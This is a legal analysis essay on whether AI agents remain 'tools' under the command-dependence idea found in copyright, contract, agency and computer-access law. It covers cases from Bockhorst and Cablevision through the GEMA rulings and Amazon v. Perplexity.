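# Command dependence as a legal test of autonomy, and how AI agents strain it

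## What command dependence means and where the law got it

Command dependence is the property of acting only when instructed and only as instructed. Courts, legislatures and regulators have long given it as a reason to class a machine as a tool and to attribute its actions to the person who used it. The phrase is a descriptive label that no statute uses as a term. The idea appears in copyright, insurance, contract and agency law, usually in a sentence or two without argument, apparently because it seemed obvious. AI agents have made it less obvious. These are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through other software to reach a goal. A person can give an agent an instruction, leave, and return to find that it has taken steps nobody spelled out. Whether such a program is still a tool depends on what lawyers meant by that word.

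### An inert instrument

The best-known statement of command dependence comes from copyright law. In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). One of its questions was who, if anyone, is the author of a work made with a computer. Its *Final Report* of 1978 concluded that the computer contributes no authorship. The report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and described it as "an inert instrument" that works only once a human has activated it, "either directly or indirectly". The report added that an activated computer can do "only what it is directed to do", and only in the way someone has directed.

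The claim that a machine starts only on command is separate from the claim that commands determine what it does next. A lottery machine starts only when an operator presses the button, but nobody directs which ball comes out. A thermostat can turn the heating on while everyone is asleep, but it still follows its setting exactly.

Both claims are also looser than they sound. CONTU did not define "indirectly", and if a chain of causes leading back to some person is enough, it's hard to think of a machine that would not qualify. "Directed" is ambiguous too, and that problem is older than the Commission. *The Evolution of Authorship* (Bridy, 2016) describes how two mathematicians, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho, programmed a Datatron computer to write pop songs in 1956. The program drew a note from a table of random numbers, kept it if it satisfied six rules of melody, and repeated this until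 it had a whole tune. (The Copyright Office refused to register one of the results, "Push Button Bertha", explaining that nobody had ever tried to register machine-written music before.) The Datatron followed its programmers' procedure at every step, but they had not chosen the melody and could not have predicted it. Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine can do "only whatever we know how to order it to perform" has the same ambiguity, because it is plainly true of the steps but much less plainly true of the result.

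CONTU described composing programs but did not address this difference. It also tied its conclusion to the technology of the day. The commissioners wrote that artificial intelligence capable of creating works independently had "not yet come to pass". They cited a letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, for the view that the prospect was too speculative to consider. They advised Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching. The "inert instrument" passage is therefore a finding about computers in 1978, though later readers have sometimes taken it for a definition. As Bridy recounts, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment objected in 1986 that programs were growing more sophisticated and interactive, and that in some cases the computer might be a co-creator.

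### The insurer's computer

Six years before CONTU reported, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit used the same idea in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company, a Corporation v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972) to decide who was responsible for a computer's mistake. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the check to the regional office but didn't mention the accident or when he had received the payment. A computer there, with neither fact in its input, reinstated the policy as of 12:01 a.m. on October 4, before the accident.

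State Farm went to court to establish that it owed nothing. Under Kansas law, a company waives a right only if it knows the facts and intentionally gives the right up. State Farm argued that nobody had intended the reinstatement, which was the unavoidable result of "the inexorable processes of a computer". The judges replied that a computer merely follows the information and directions given by "its human programmers", and that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

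State Farm and the court both described the machine as rigid and unimaginative. The court thought this rigidity showed that the reinstatement was State Farm's act, while State Farm thought it showed that the reinstatement wasn't really its own.

The error in this case could be traced to a person, since State Farm conceded that the payment would never have been entered into the computer if the local agent had mentioned the accident. Several State Farm employees also knew about the accident by October 6, four days before the notice went out, and the company did not tell Bockhorst that he lacked cover until mid-November. The court did not have to consider an output that nobody could trace to an input, so anyone who quotes its sentence as a general rule about computers is extending it.

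Half a century later, Air Canada tried something close to the reverse argument, that its machine was too independent to act for it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the dispute. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. Air Canada denied liability for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" say, which a British Columbia tribunal took as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this, and Air Canada lost. The company in the earlier case had also lost, after arguing that its machine was too mechanical to act for it.

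### A tool that runs unattended

By the late 1990s businesses were letting computers place and accept orders without anyone checking them, and a rule about typewriters no longer covered this very well. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model state statute meant to give electronic records and signatures legal effect. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated device that someone uses "independently to initiate an action", or to answer electronic messages and performances, "without review or action by an individual".

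In comment 5 to section 2, the drafters take more than one position on the electronic agent. They first confine it to "a tool function" and reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". However, they add that within the parameters of its programming, this tool can initiate dealings, respond to other parties and interact with their electronic agents "without further attention" from the party who activated it.

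The drafters' example is a carmaker whose computer receives information within preset parameters and sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. No person on either side has looked at the transaction, but the drafters still treat this as tool use. In effect, they dropped the requirement that anyone watch the tool. They also separated two events that happen together when someone uses a typewriter. A person activates the program, and the program then initiates the order, perhaps months later.

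In the comment's next paragraph, the drafters explain that the Act is based on the assumption that an electronic agent works "only within the technical strictures of its preset programming". But they thought it conceivable that programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" would arrive within the Act's useful life. Borrowing from a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, they describe computers that learn from experience, change their own instructions and devise new ones. If that happens, they write, "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

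The drafters don't say what "accordingly" means, and two readings are open. A court could stretch the definition to take in autonomous programs, so that the user remains bound under section 14, which makes contracts formed by electronic agents effective. Or a court could decide that a program with something like volition goes beyond the "tool function" and falls outside the definition. The first reading is probably easier. The statutory definition doesn't mention preset programming, which appears only in the comment, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws states in its prefatory note that the actions of machines which people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. But under that reading, a court could no longer rely on the stated reason for holding the user responsible, the tool's lack of volition, and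 would have to supply another.

### Instrumentalities, "at present"

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, addressed the question through the law of agency, which governs one person's power to act for another. Its Restatements summarize the common law, and courts often follow them, though they aren't bound to. Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. The comment continues, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

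This resembles CONTU's sentence but rests mainly on a different reason. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its principal drafter), explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that principals and agents must both be persons, able to hold rights and owe obligations, and that a program can do neither. By that reasoning, a program would remain an instrumentality however independently it behaved, just as a corporation is a person even though it can't do anything without people.

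The words "At present" suggest the opposite, because they make the rule sound like a description of current software. The source behind them suggests the same. The Restatement relies on a single article, by Joseph Sommer. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that one of Sommer's reasons was that a programmed machine lacks volition, because it merely responds to its internal programming and to external parameters. Powell concludes that the Restatement was written with only automated systems in mind. That would leave open whether the rule applies to systems that can cope with surroundings and events no one anticipated.

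This view has some merit, but the Restatement's treatment of animals counts against it. The same comment groups animals with inanimate objects rather than with persons, and the accompanying note cites a Massachusetts case in which a dog was an instrumentality, as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. A dog has purposes of its own and often ignores instructions, so if a dog can be an instrumentality, the label doesn't require command dependence. Powell reads the Restatement as setting some threshold of autonomy for personhood, but the dog example suggests that independence alone isn't enough to meet it.

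Kolt documents a disagreement among scholars over whether agency law can apply to software. Matthew Scherer has argued that the law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to go against their instructions, so software's unpredictability should not prevent the law from applying. Anthony Bellia thought that the relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would not be recognizable as that of principal and agent.

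### Four parts of one test

Taken together, these texts contain four ideas, which it helps to name.

- The *activation condition*: the system does nothing until a person starts it. CONTU states this outright, and UETA's drafters take it for granted.
- The *content condition*: the instruction or the program settles what the system does. This is the idea the judges used in *Bockhorst*.
- The *supervision condition*: a person watches, approves or can step in between the instruction and the act. CONTU came near it in describing computer-made works as partly the result of "direct discretionary intervention" by a human. UETA does without it.
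- The *attribution rule*: the act counts as the act of the person who gave the instruction. This is a consequence that lawyers draw and not a fact about the machine.

This division is analytical, and courts rarely separate the parts. CONTU discussed activation and content in consecutive sentences without distinguishing them, and the *Bockhorst* court did the same with content and attribution. There was no reason to separate them for a typewriter, since someone sits down, presses the keys and sees each letter appear. The distinction already matters for the carmaker's computer, because somebody activated it and its parameters determine when it orders, but nobody supervises the order. It matters more for AI agents, because they run in an agent loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and is called again to choose the next one.

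The attribution rule can be justified with or without the other parts of the test. In *Bockhorst*, the act belongs to the company because the computer did only what people told it to do. On that reasoning, the case for attribution weakens as the content condition weakens. But the Restatement's personhood argument doesn't depend on the conditions. A program can't bear responsibility, so any responsibility must fall on a person, however independent the program is.

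### Two kinds of agent, and what the label decides

The word "agent" is confusing here because lawyers and computer scientists use it differently. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control and with power to bind the principal. Desai and Riedl explain that the relationship rests on the consent of both sides and that the agent owes duties of loyalty and care. An AI agent has not consented to anything and owes no such duties. Kolt uses the term for a system with the technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement, which describes the software's abilities and leaves its legal status open. UETA's "electronic agent", which covers simple ordering programs as well as sophisticated ones, is not a legal agent either.

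The law has never held legal agents to the content condition. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose employer says only that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. This choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because the test is what the assistant could reasonably believe the employer wanted. People hire legal agents partly to avoid specifying everything.

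Desai and Riedl accept that no one can specify exactly what an AI agent should do once it operates in the world, and that agents built on language models have no discrete limit to the actions they can generate. They still call these systems tools. Kolt calls them "not mere tools, but *actors*", and *Machines Without Principals*, a law review article on driverless cars and other fully autonomous machines, predicts that such machines "will not be tools". The disagreement is partly over the word "tool". Desai and Riedl use it for something that cannot consent or respond to the threat of liability. Kolt uses it for something that performs a narrow task while a person largely keeps full control, so a system can be a tool in one sense and not in the other.

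The label still has practical effects. Counterintuitively, calling a program a tool can leave its user with fewer defenses against liability. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes on a "frolic", the cases' term for a venture outside the scope of the job. DeMott denies software users any such escape. In DeMott's view, if a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences in agency law are the same as for a faulty fax machine. Contract law works similarly. A principal can object that a legal agent exceeded its authority, and the dispute then depends on what the agent and the other party could reasonably believe. Under UETA's tool theory, however, the machine's actions bind its user without any inquiry into what the machine believed.

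*Operational Agency* (2026) raises the concern that autonomous systems open a gap in the law, because the system cannot be sued and its autonomy shields the people around it from liability. Treating the program as an instrumentality answers only part of this concern. It settles whose instrument the program was, but many claims also require proof that a person was careless or meant harm. That is harder to show when the person gave a harmless instruction and the program chose the harmful step.

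In copyright law, calling the computer a tool helps its user, because the author is then, in CONTU's words, "one who employs the computer". If the computer is considered more than a tool, the work probably has no author and no copyright, since CONTU required at least minimal human creative effort for protection.

Some rules cover only machines that act without human intervention, so a provider can try to avoid them by arguing that its agent is only a tool. The European Union's AI Act leaves less room for that argument. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent" and that its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that need a person to confirm every action and agents that need no confirmation. Even if a provider persuades a European regulator that its agent is only a tool, it may still be selling an AI system under the Act.

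## Copying on command: whose act is it?

The attribution rule attributes an act to whoever gave the instruction, which is simple when one party gave all the instructions. In *Bockhorst*, State Farm was responsible for both the program and the information entered into it. But when a customer presses a button on a machine that another company designed, owns and runs, the customer and the company have both instructed it. American copyright law has a body of cases on this because copying is a strict-liability wrong. A person can infringe by making an unauthorized copy without knowing it is infringement, so liability depends heavily on who made the copy.

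The modern rule comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted writings by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an internet discussion group. Computers at Netcom, the internet provider that carried the messages, copied them automatically, as they did all others. A federal court in California declined to treat Netcom as the copier, reasoning that even strict liability should require "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a customer merely uses the provider's system to make a copy. Lawyers now call this element *volitional conduct*, meaning the deliberate act that makes someone the direct maker of a copy.

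The court did not clear Netcom entirely. The Church had complained to Netcom about the postings, and the court thought a provider that knows of an infringement and still helps it continue might be liable for contributory infringement. This is a form of secondary liability, which holds one person responsible for a copy that another person made.

### The recorder in another building

Thirteen years later, the Second Circuit Court of Appeals applied the idea to a system built for copying in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), usually called *Cablevision* after the cable operator that won. Cablevision wanted to offer a video recorder that kept recordings on the company's hard disks instead of in a box under the television. A subscriber would pick a program from an on-screen guide or press "record" while watching. Cablevision split its programming into two streams and sent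 one to viewers as usual. The other ran through a server that held a tenth of a second of each channel at a time and checked whether any subscriber had asked to record it. If someone had, the data went to a portion of a disk reserved for that subscriber. Otherwise, new data overwrote it.

Studios and television networks sued, alleging only direct infringement, and Cablevision waived any defense of fair use. That left the question of who made the recordings. The trial judge ruled that Cablevision made them, "albeit at the customer's request", because it owned and maintained the equipment, decided which channels were available and had a continuing relationship with its subscribers.

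The Second Circuit reversed. It found that Cablevision had acted deliberately in designing, housing and maintaining the system, and that the customer had acted deliberately in ordering a copy of a specific program. The person who presses the button on a home video recorder makes the recording, no matter who built or owns the machine. The judges saw no good reason to treat a subscriber differently because the machine was somewhere else.

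The trial judge had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that makes course packs for professors, and courts hold such shops directly liable. The Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that asking a human employee, who then decides to run the copier, differs from giving a command to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct".

The professor's request and the finished course pack could be the same whether an employee or a machine makes the copy. The employee adds nothing to the content but does decide to make the copy, and the employer answers for that decision. When a machine does the copying, nobody makes a decision between the request and the copy, so the court attributed the act to the customer. It could have attributed the act to the company instead. The *Bockhorst* judges also started from a computer that merely follows directions, and they attributed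 its act to the business that ran it. The fact that a machine follows instructions is a reason not to treat it as the actor, but it doesn't help to choose between two parties who both gave it instructions.

The Second Circuit therefore looked at control over content. Cablevision chose the channels but not what they showed, so it had much less control than a video-on-demand operator, which picks the individual films. The judges thought choosing channels was closer to the copying than opening a copy shop, but not close enough to displace the customer as the person who makes the copies.

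The opinion also covers copying that no customer ordered. The server briefly stored every program whether or not anyone wanted to record it, and nobody disputed that Cablevision did this. (The company escaped liability because the data lasted 1.2 seconds at most, too short to count as a copy.) So when the system ran without a customer's command, the act could be attributed only to its operator.

### Aereo's antennas

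Aereo, a start-up, designed its service around another part of *Cablevision*, which held that playing a recording back to the one subscriber who had ordered it was not a performance "to the public". Aereo kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a central location. When a subscriber chose a broadcast program, a server assigned them an antenna, saved a separate copy of the program and streamed it over the internet a few seconds behind the broadcast.

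In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Aereo itself performed the programs publicly. Justice Breyer's majority opinion relied on the history of the Copyright Act, which Congress had rewritten in 1976 to cover cable systems that relayed broadcasts, after earlier decisions had treated those systems as extensions of the viewer's own equipment. Aereo's equipment stood idle until a subscriber chose a program, but the majority considered Aereo so similar to those cable systems that this difference was not critical. It added that for other kinds of services, the user's part in operating the equipment and selecting the content might well matter.

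Justice Scalia, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have applied the volitional-conduct rule and found that the subscribers did the performing. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers library cards. Under his reasoning, automation isn't always a defense. A video-on-demand service responds to its users as automatically as a photocopier does, but it chooses the content, and Scalia counted that choice as a volitional act.

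The majority neither adopted the volitional-conduct rule nor rejected it by name. Because the majority relied so heavily on the resemblance to cable, lower courts have mostly kept applying the rule. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, held in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that the rule still applied. It treated volition as a requirement of proximate cause, meaning that the defendant's conduct must be closely enough connected to the copying.

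### What *Cox* took away

The judges in *Cablevision* thought copyright owners still had a remedy against providers through contributory liability. They wrote that this doctrine "buttressed" their refusal to hold the company directly liable and "stands ready to provide adequate protection". They also thought that most of the trial judge's reasons, such as the continuing relationship with subscribers, were more relevant to contributory liability. Scalia made a similar point in *Aereo*, noting that the networks had other claims not yet before the Court.

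In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* made contributory liability much harder to establish. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were infringing, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider "affirmatively" induced the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough. The justices all agreed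 on the result, but Justice Sotomayor argued in a concurrence for keeping liability for material contribution as well, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports.

Cablevision's recorder would probably pass this test. Control over the channels and a continuing relationship with subscribers don't by themselves prove intent. The recorder existed "only to produce a copy", as the Second Circuit put it, but that probably doesn't mean it was tailored to infringement, because many of those copies would have been lawful. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that recording a broadcast to watch later is generally fair use. Copyright owners would therefore lose the protection that the Second Circuit described as standing ready.

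Vicarious liability, another form of secondary liability, applies to someone who could have stopped an infringement and profited directly from it. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that the Fourth Circuit had already reversed the vicarious liability verdict against Cox, and that the Supreme Court considered only contributory liability. The Fourth Circuit reversed because subscribers paid Cox the same fee whether or not they infringed. Companies that sell AI models by subscription could make the same argument, though a copyright owner might reply that the ability to produce famous characters helps attract subscribers.

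It is unclear how much *Cox* weakens *Cablevision*. The argument about who presses the button doesn't depend on contributory liability, and the word "buttressed" suggests that such liability was only an additional support. However, the Second Circuit also left open whether a party could contribute so much to a copy that it is directly liable even though someone else made the copy. A court that wanted to close the gap in liability could rely on that reservation without overruling *Cablevision*.

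### What counts as steering

A subscriber who orders a recording of a film determines everything it will contain, but a prompt to a generative model usually determines far less of the output. The Munich Regional Court I has twice decided whether the user or the provider produced such a model's output, and both times it held the provider responsible. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, brought both cases.

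The first case, against OpenAI, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, the court held that simple prompts do not shift liability for the output to the user.

The second case was a much harder test of this because the users had done more. It concerned Suno, whose music generator turns lyrics and a style description into a finished recording. For each of six songs, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the title, the original lyrics and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompts repeatedly, 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and between 4 and 124 times for the others, and took the clearest imitations to court.

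Suno argued that the user alone was responsible, because no output exists without a prompt and GEMA had made 338 targeted attempts. Suno said that the full lyrics had given the model as much context as possible, and that their syllables and stresses had shaped the rhythm and the melodic line.

The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) rejected this. Suno had selected the training data, designed the model and trained it until it memorized the songs, so Suno's model determined what the outputs contained. The court called GEMA's prompts simple and open-ended. It distinguished them from steering, by which it meant a series of changed inputs that deliberately push the output in some direction, for example through evaluations or suggestions. Repeating a prompt did not count as steering. The model calculates probabilities for what comes next, and the system then picks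 partly at random. Running the same prompt on the same model again, even 176 times, does not change those probabilities.

Suno's system had already made the copies when GEMA picked the best match. GEMA's selection may have influenced the result, but it came too late to be the act of copying.

The lyrics are a more serious difficulty. A prompt with the title and complete words of "Forever Young" identifies the song about as precisely as a click in Cablevision's program guide. In *Cablevision*, ordering "a copy of a specific program" was enough to make the customer the copier, even though the customer supplied none of its content. The Munich judges gave more weight to who had supplied the melody, and the user hadn't. (Whether a prompt makes its writer the *author* of the output is a separate question.)

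German law has a counterpart to *Cablevision*. In cases about services that record internet radio for their customers, the Federal Court of Justice has treated the user as the maker of the copy. The Munich court distinguished these cases, reasoning that Suno's model "is not a recording device". It held that a user who merely triggers a reproduction with a prompt is not its maker, as long as the provider controls the process. It left room for a different result if the user provokes the output.

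The judges also had to consider American law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States. They concluded that the outputs would be Suno's direct infringement there too. This conclusion is less convincing, because their short explanation cites a treatise but does not discuss volitional conduct, the first thing an American defendant would raise.

Neither German ruling was settled in August 2026, when Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) described the Suno judgment as not final and the OpenAI case as pending on appeal. A Hungarian court has put a similar question about Google's Gemini chatbot to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It asked whether the provider reproduces a press article when a user's instruction matches or refers to the article's text and the answer displays some of it. In a non-binding opinion, Advocate General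 Maciej Szpunar took the view that a chatbot's retrieval and reuse of online articles can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances, according to the court's press release of November 3, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

### Midjourney

The same question has reached an American court in a suit against Midjourney, whose service generates images from written prompts. In their complaint, Disney and Universal call the service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorized copies. In one of their examples, described by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a user types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" and receives an image that closely resembles Disney's character. The studios say Midjourney itself reproduces, displays and distributes such images. Warner Bros. has brought a similar suit, and the court has consolidated the two.

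The vending machine comparison is slightly awkward for the studios, since the machine also does nothing until a customer presses a button. It helps them because the owner has stocked the machine, which would bring Midjourney closer to Scalia's video-on-demand service, which has chosen its content, than to a copy shop. Midjourney could answer that nobody stocked this picture, which did not exist until the user asked for it. It could add that selecting a huge set of training images resembles choosing channels more than choosing films, and *Cablevision* held that choosing channels wasn't enough. However, Cablevision's customers got exactly the program they had ordered, whereas Midjourney's user typed four words and the model supplied the face, the fur and the lighting.

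In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, relying on *Cox*. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports its argument that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that Midjourney was misreading the decision and that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement.

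The motion doesn't cover the claim that Midjourney makes the images itself. But if Midjourney won the motion and later persuaded the court that users make the images, the studios would have few claims left about the images beyond vicarious liability and suits against individual subscribers. They could still pursue their claim, noted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that Midjourney copied their works without permission to train its system, because that claim doesn't depend on who makes the images.

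The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in the autumn, and the court had not decided who makes the images. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on September 29 a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure that requires Midjourney to hand over all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models. Those files should show which of the studios' films Midjourney trained on, and perhaps how deliberately it chose them.

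## Amazon v. Perplexity: a browsing agent held to be a tool

A generative model answers a prompt with one output, but an AI shopping agent takes many steps on other companies' websites, whose owners may not want it there. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide who counts as the visitor under computer-access law when a customer uses such an agent. It held in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* that the customer was the visitor and Perplexity's shopping agent was a tool.

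### The suit and the injunction

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can look for and buy products when a user asks. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says it detected Comet in its store in August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released new versions to avoid detection. On October 31, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* to stop using Comet's agents "to covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites.

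Amazon sued four days later. It alleged that Comet posed as a human customer using Google Chrome, and that hackers could hijack the agent to get at customers' data. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI* (2025) quotes the complaint as saying that Perplexity's trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". According to Courthouse News, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising revenue, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs".

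Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking that carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and that in doing so it obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

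On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that Amazon could get only by showing that it would probably win. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). She thought the question was close. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on March 16, the day before it was due to take effect.

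Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough after the letter. It compared the situation to a person who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw this person out even though the friend agreed to lend the key.

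Under this approach the provider is a visitor in its own right and needs permission from the website as well as from the user. Perplexity's case is clearly similar, since Amazon had also sent a letter and put up technical blocks. But the lawyer Kieran McCarthy objected in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, that Chesney had skipped the new issue of whether an AI agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant. The objection is fair, because the answer affects whether the provider counts as a second visitor at all. Nobody considers Google a visitor to Amazon when someone opens the site in Chrome.

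### The route of a click

The three appeal judges sounded skeptical of Perplexity when they heard the case on June 11, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

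In the end the judges relied less on analogy than on the path the data took. The fullest account of their reasoning is in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The path has five steps:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. Comet is running on the user's own computer.
2. Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers, as any browser would, and displays it.
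3. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers along with the user's instructions.
4. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction about what to do on the page.
5. The Assistant carries out that instruction in the browser. If this calls for a new page, the browser requests it from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity's servers receive information from the customer's account and send commands back through the browser on the customer's machine. Chesney had stressed that private account information reached Perplexity, but the appeal judges held that receiving screenshots and instructing the Assistant "by themselves" did not mean that Perplexity had gained entry to Amazon's servers.

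The Ninth Circuit came very close to the idea of command dependence when it wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The Assistant therefore had two sources of commands. The user satisfied the activation condition by asking for a product. But a request for, say, a phone case doesn't specify which link to click or which box to fill in, and the Assistant depended on Perplexity's servers for those steps. If the content condition had decided the case, Perplexity might well have lost.

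### A tool, but whose?

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the two authorities they cited, the Cambridge English Dictionary and a statutory definition of "whoever" that lists individuals, corporations and other organizations. That definition comes from the chapter of federal law on firearms. "However advanced" the Assistant currently was, the judges wrote, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

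A much more independent agent would still be a tool under this reasoning, as it would under the Restatement of Agency, though the word "currently" leaves a little room for another view.

The sentence about tools, which has attracted the most attention, can't have decided the case alone, because it rules out only the Assistant as the one accessing Amazon. The definition of "whoever" expressly includes corporations such as Perplexity, and a corporation can use a tool to break into a computer. The judges therefore asked separately whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon. They answered that the user was accessing Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant".

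Perplexity argued that its Assistant acted at the user's direction, so any intent to enter Amazon's protected pages was the user's. In its reply brief, summarized in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), it denied that building a browser and automatically responding to prompts amounted to intentional access. This argument resembles the volitional-conduct defense in copyright law. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers played an active part by directing the Assistant around Amazon's protected pages. It called the users intermediaries between Perplexity and the store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*.

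Amazon's description has some force because, by the judges' own account, Perplexity's servers analyzed each page and selected the next action, which is much more than Google does when someone shops in Chrome. The best answer is that the CFAA prohibits access, which the judges equated with gaining entry, and a company can influence what someone does inside a building without going in. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker had asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The judges did not have to answer that question because they never treated the Assistant as a possible wrongdoer.

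The judges also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favor. Amazon's suit was civil, but the same words of the CFAA also define a crime and must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, and they thought it strayed far from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking. Lenity was probably a secondary reason, since the judges had already found that the plain language favored Perplexity.

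Their reasoning on the California claim is less convincing. They accepted that "access" is broader in that statute, and that the inquiry covers the person "accessing or causing the access". They held that this claim failed too, because they had found that the user accessed Amazon. But when Perplexity's servers send the Assistant an instruction to click a link and the browser then requests the page, Perplexity has at least arguably caused the access.

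### What the judges left open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion. The holding covers only the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence then before the court. It doesn't address tort claims and, according to a footnote, it leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling was not a final judgment, since the appeal was only about the injunction. The judges also found that the other considerations for an injunction favored Perplexity, partly because a ban "would impair consumer choice".

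The opinion did not overrule *Power Ventures*. The judges distinguished it because here the users reached Amazon through their own computers. If Perplexity itself never accessed Amazon's computers, it needed no permission, so the judges did not have to decide whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal. Under *Power Ventures* it cannot, at least after a cease-and-desist letter like Facebook's, and that rule still applies to a provider that does access the website's computers.

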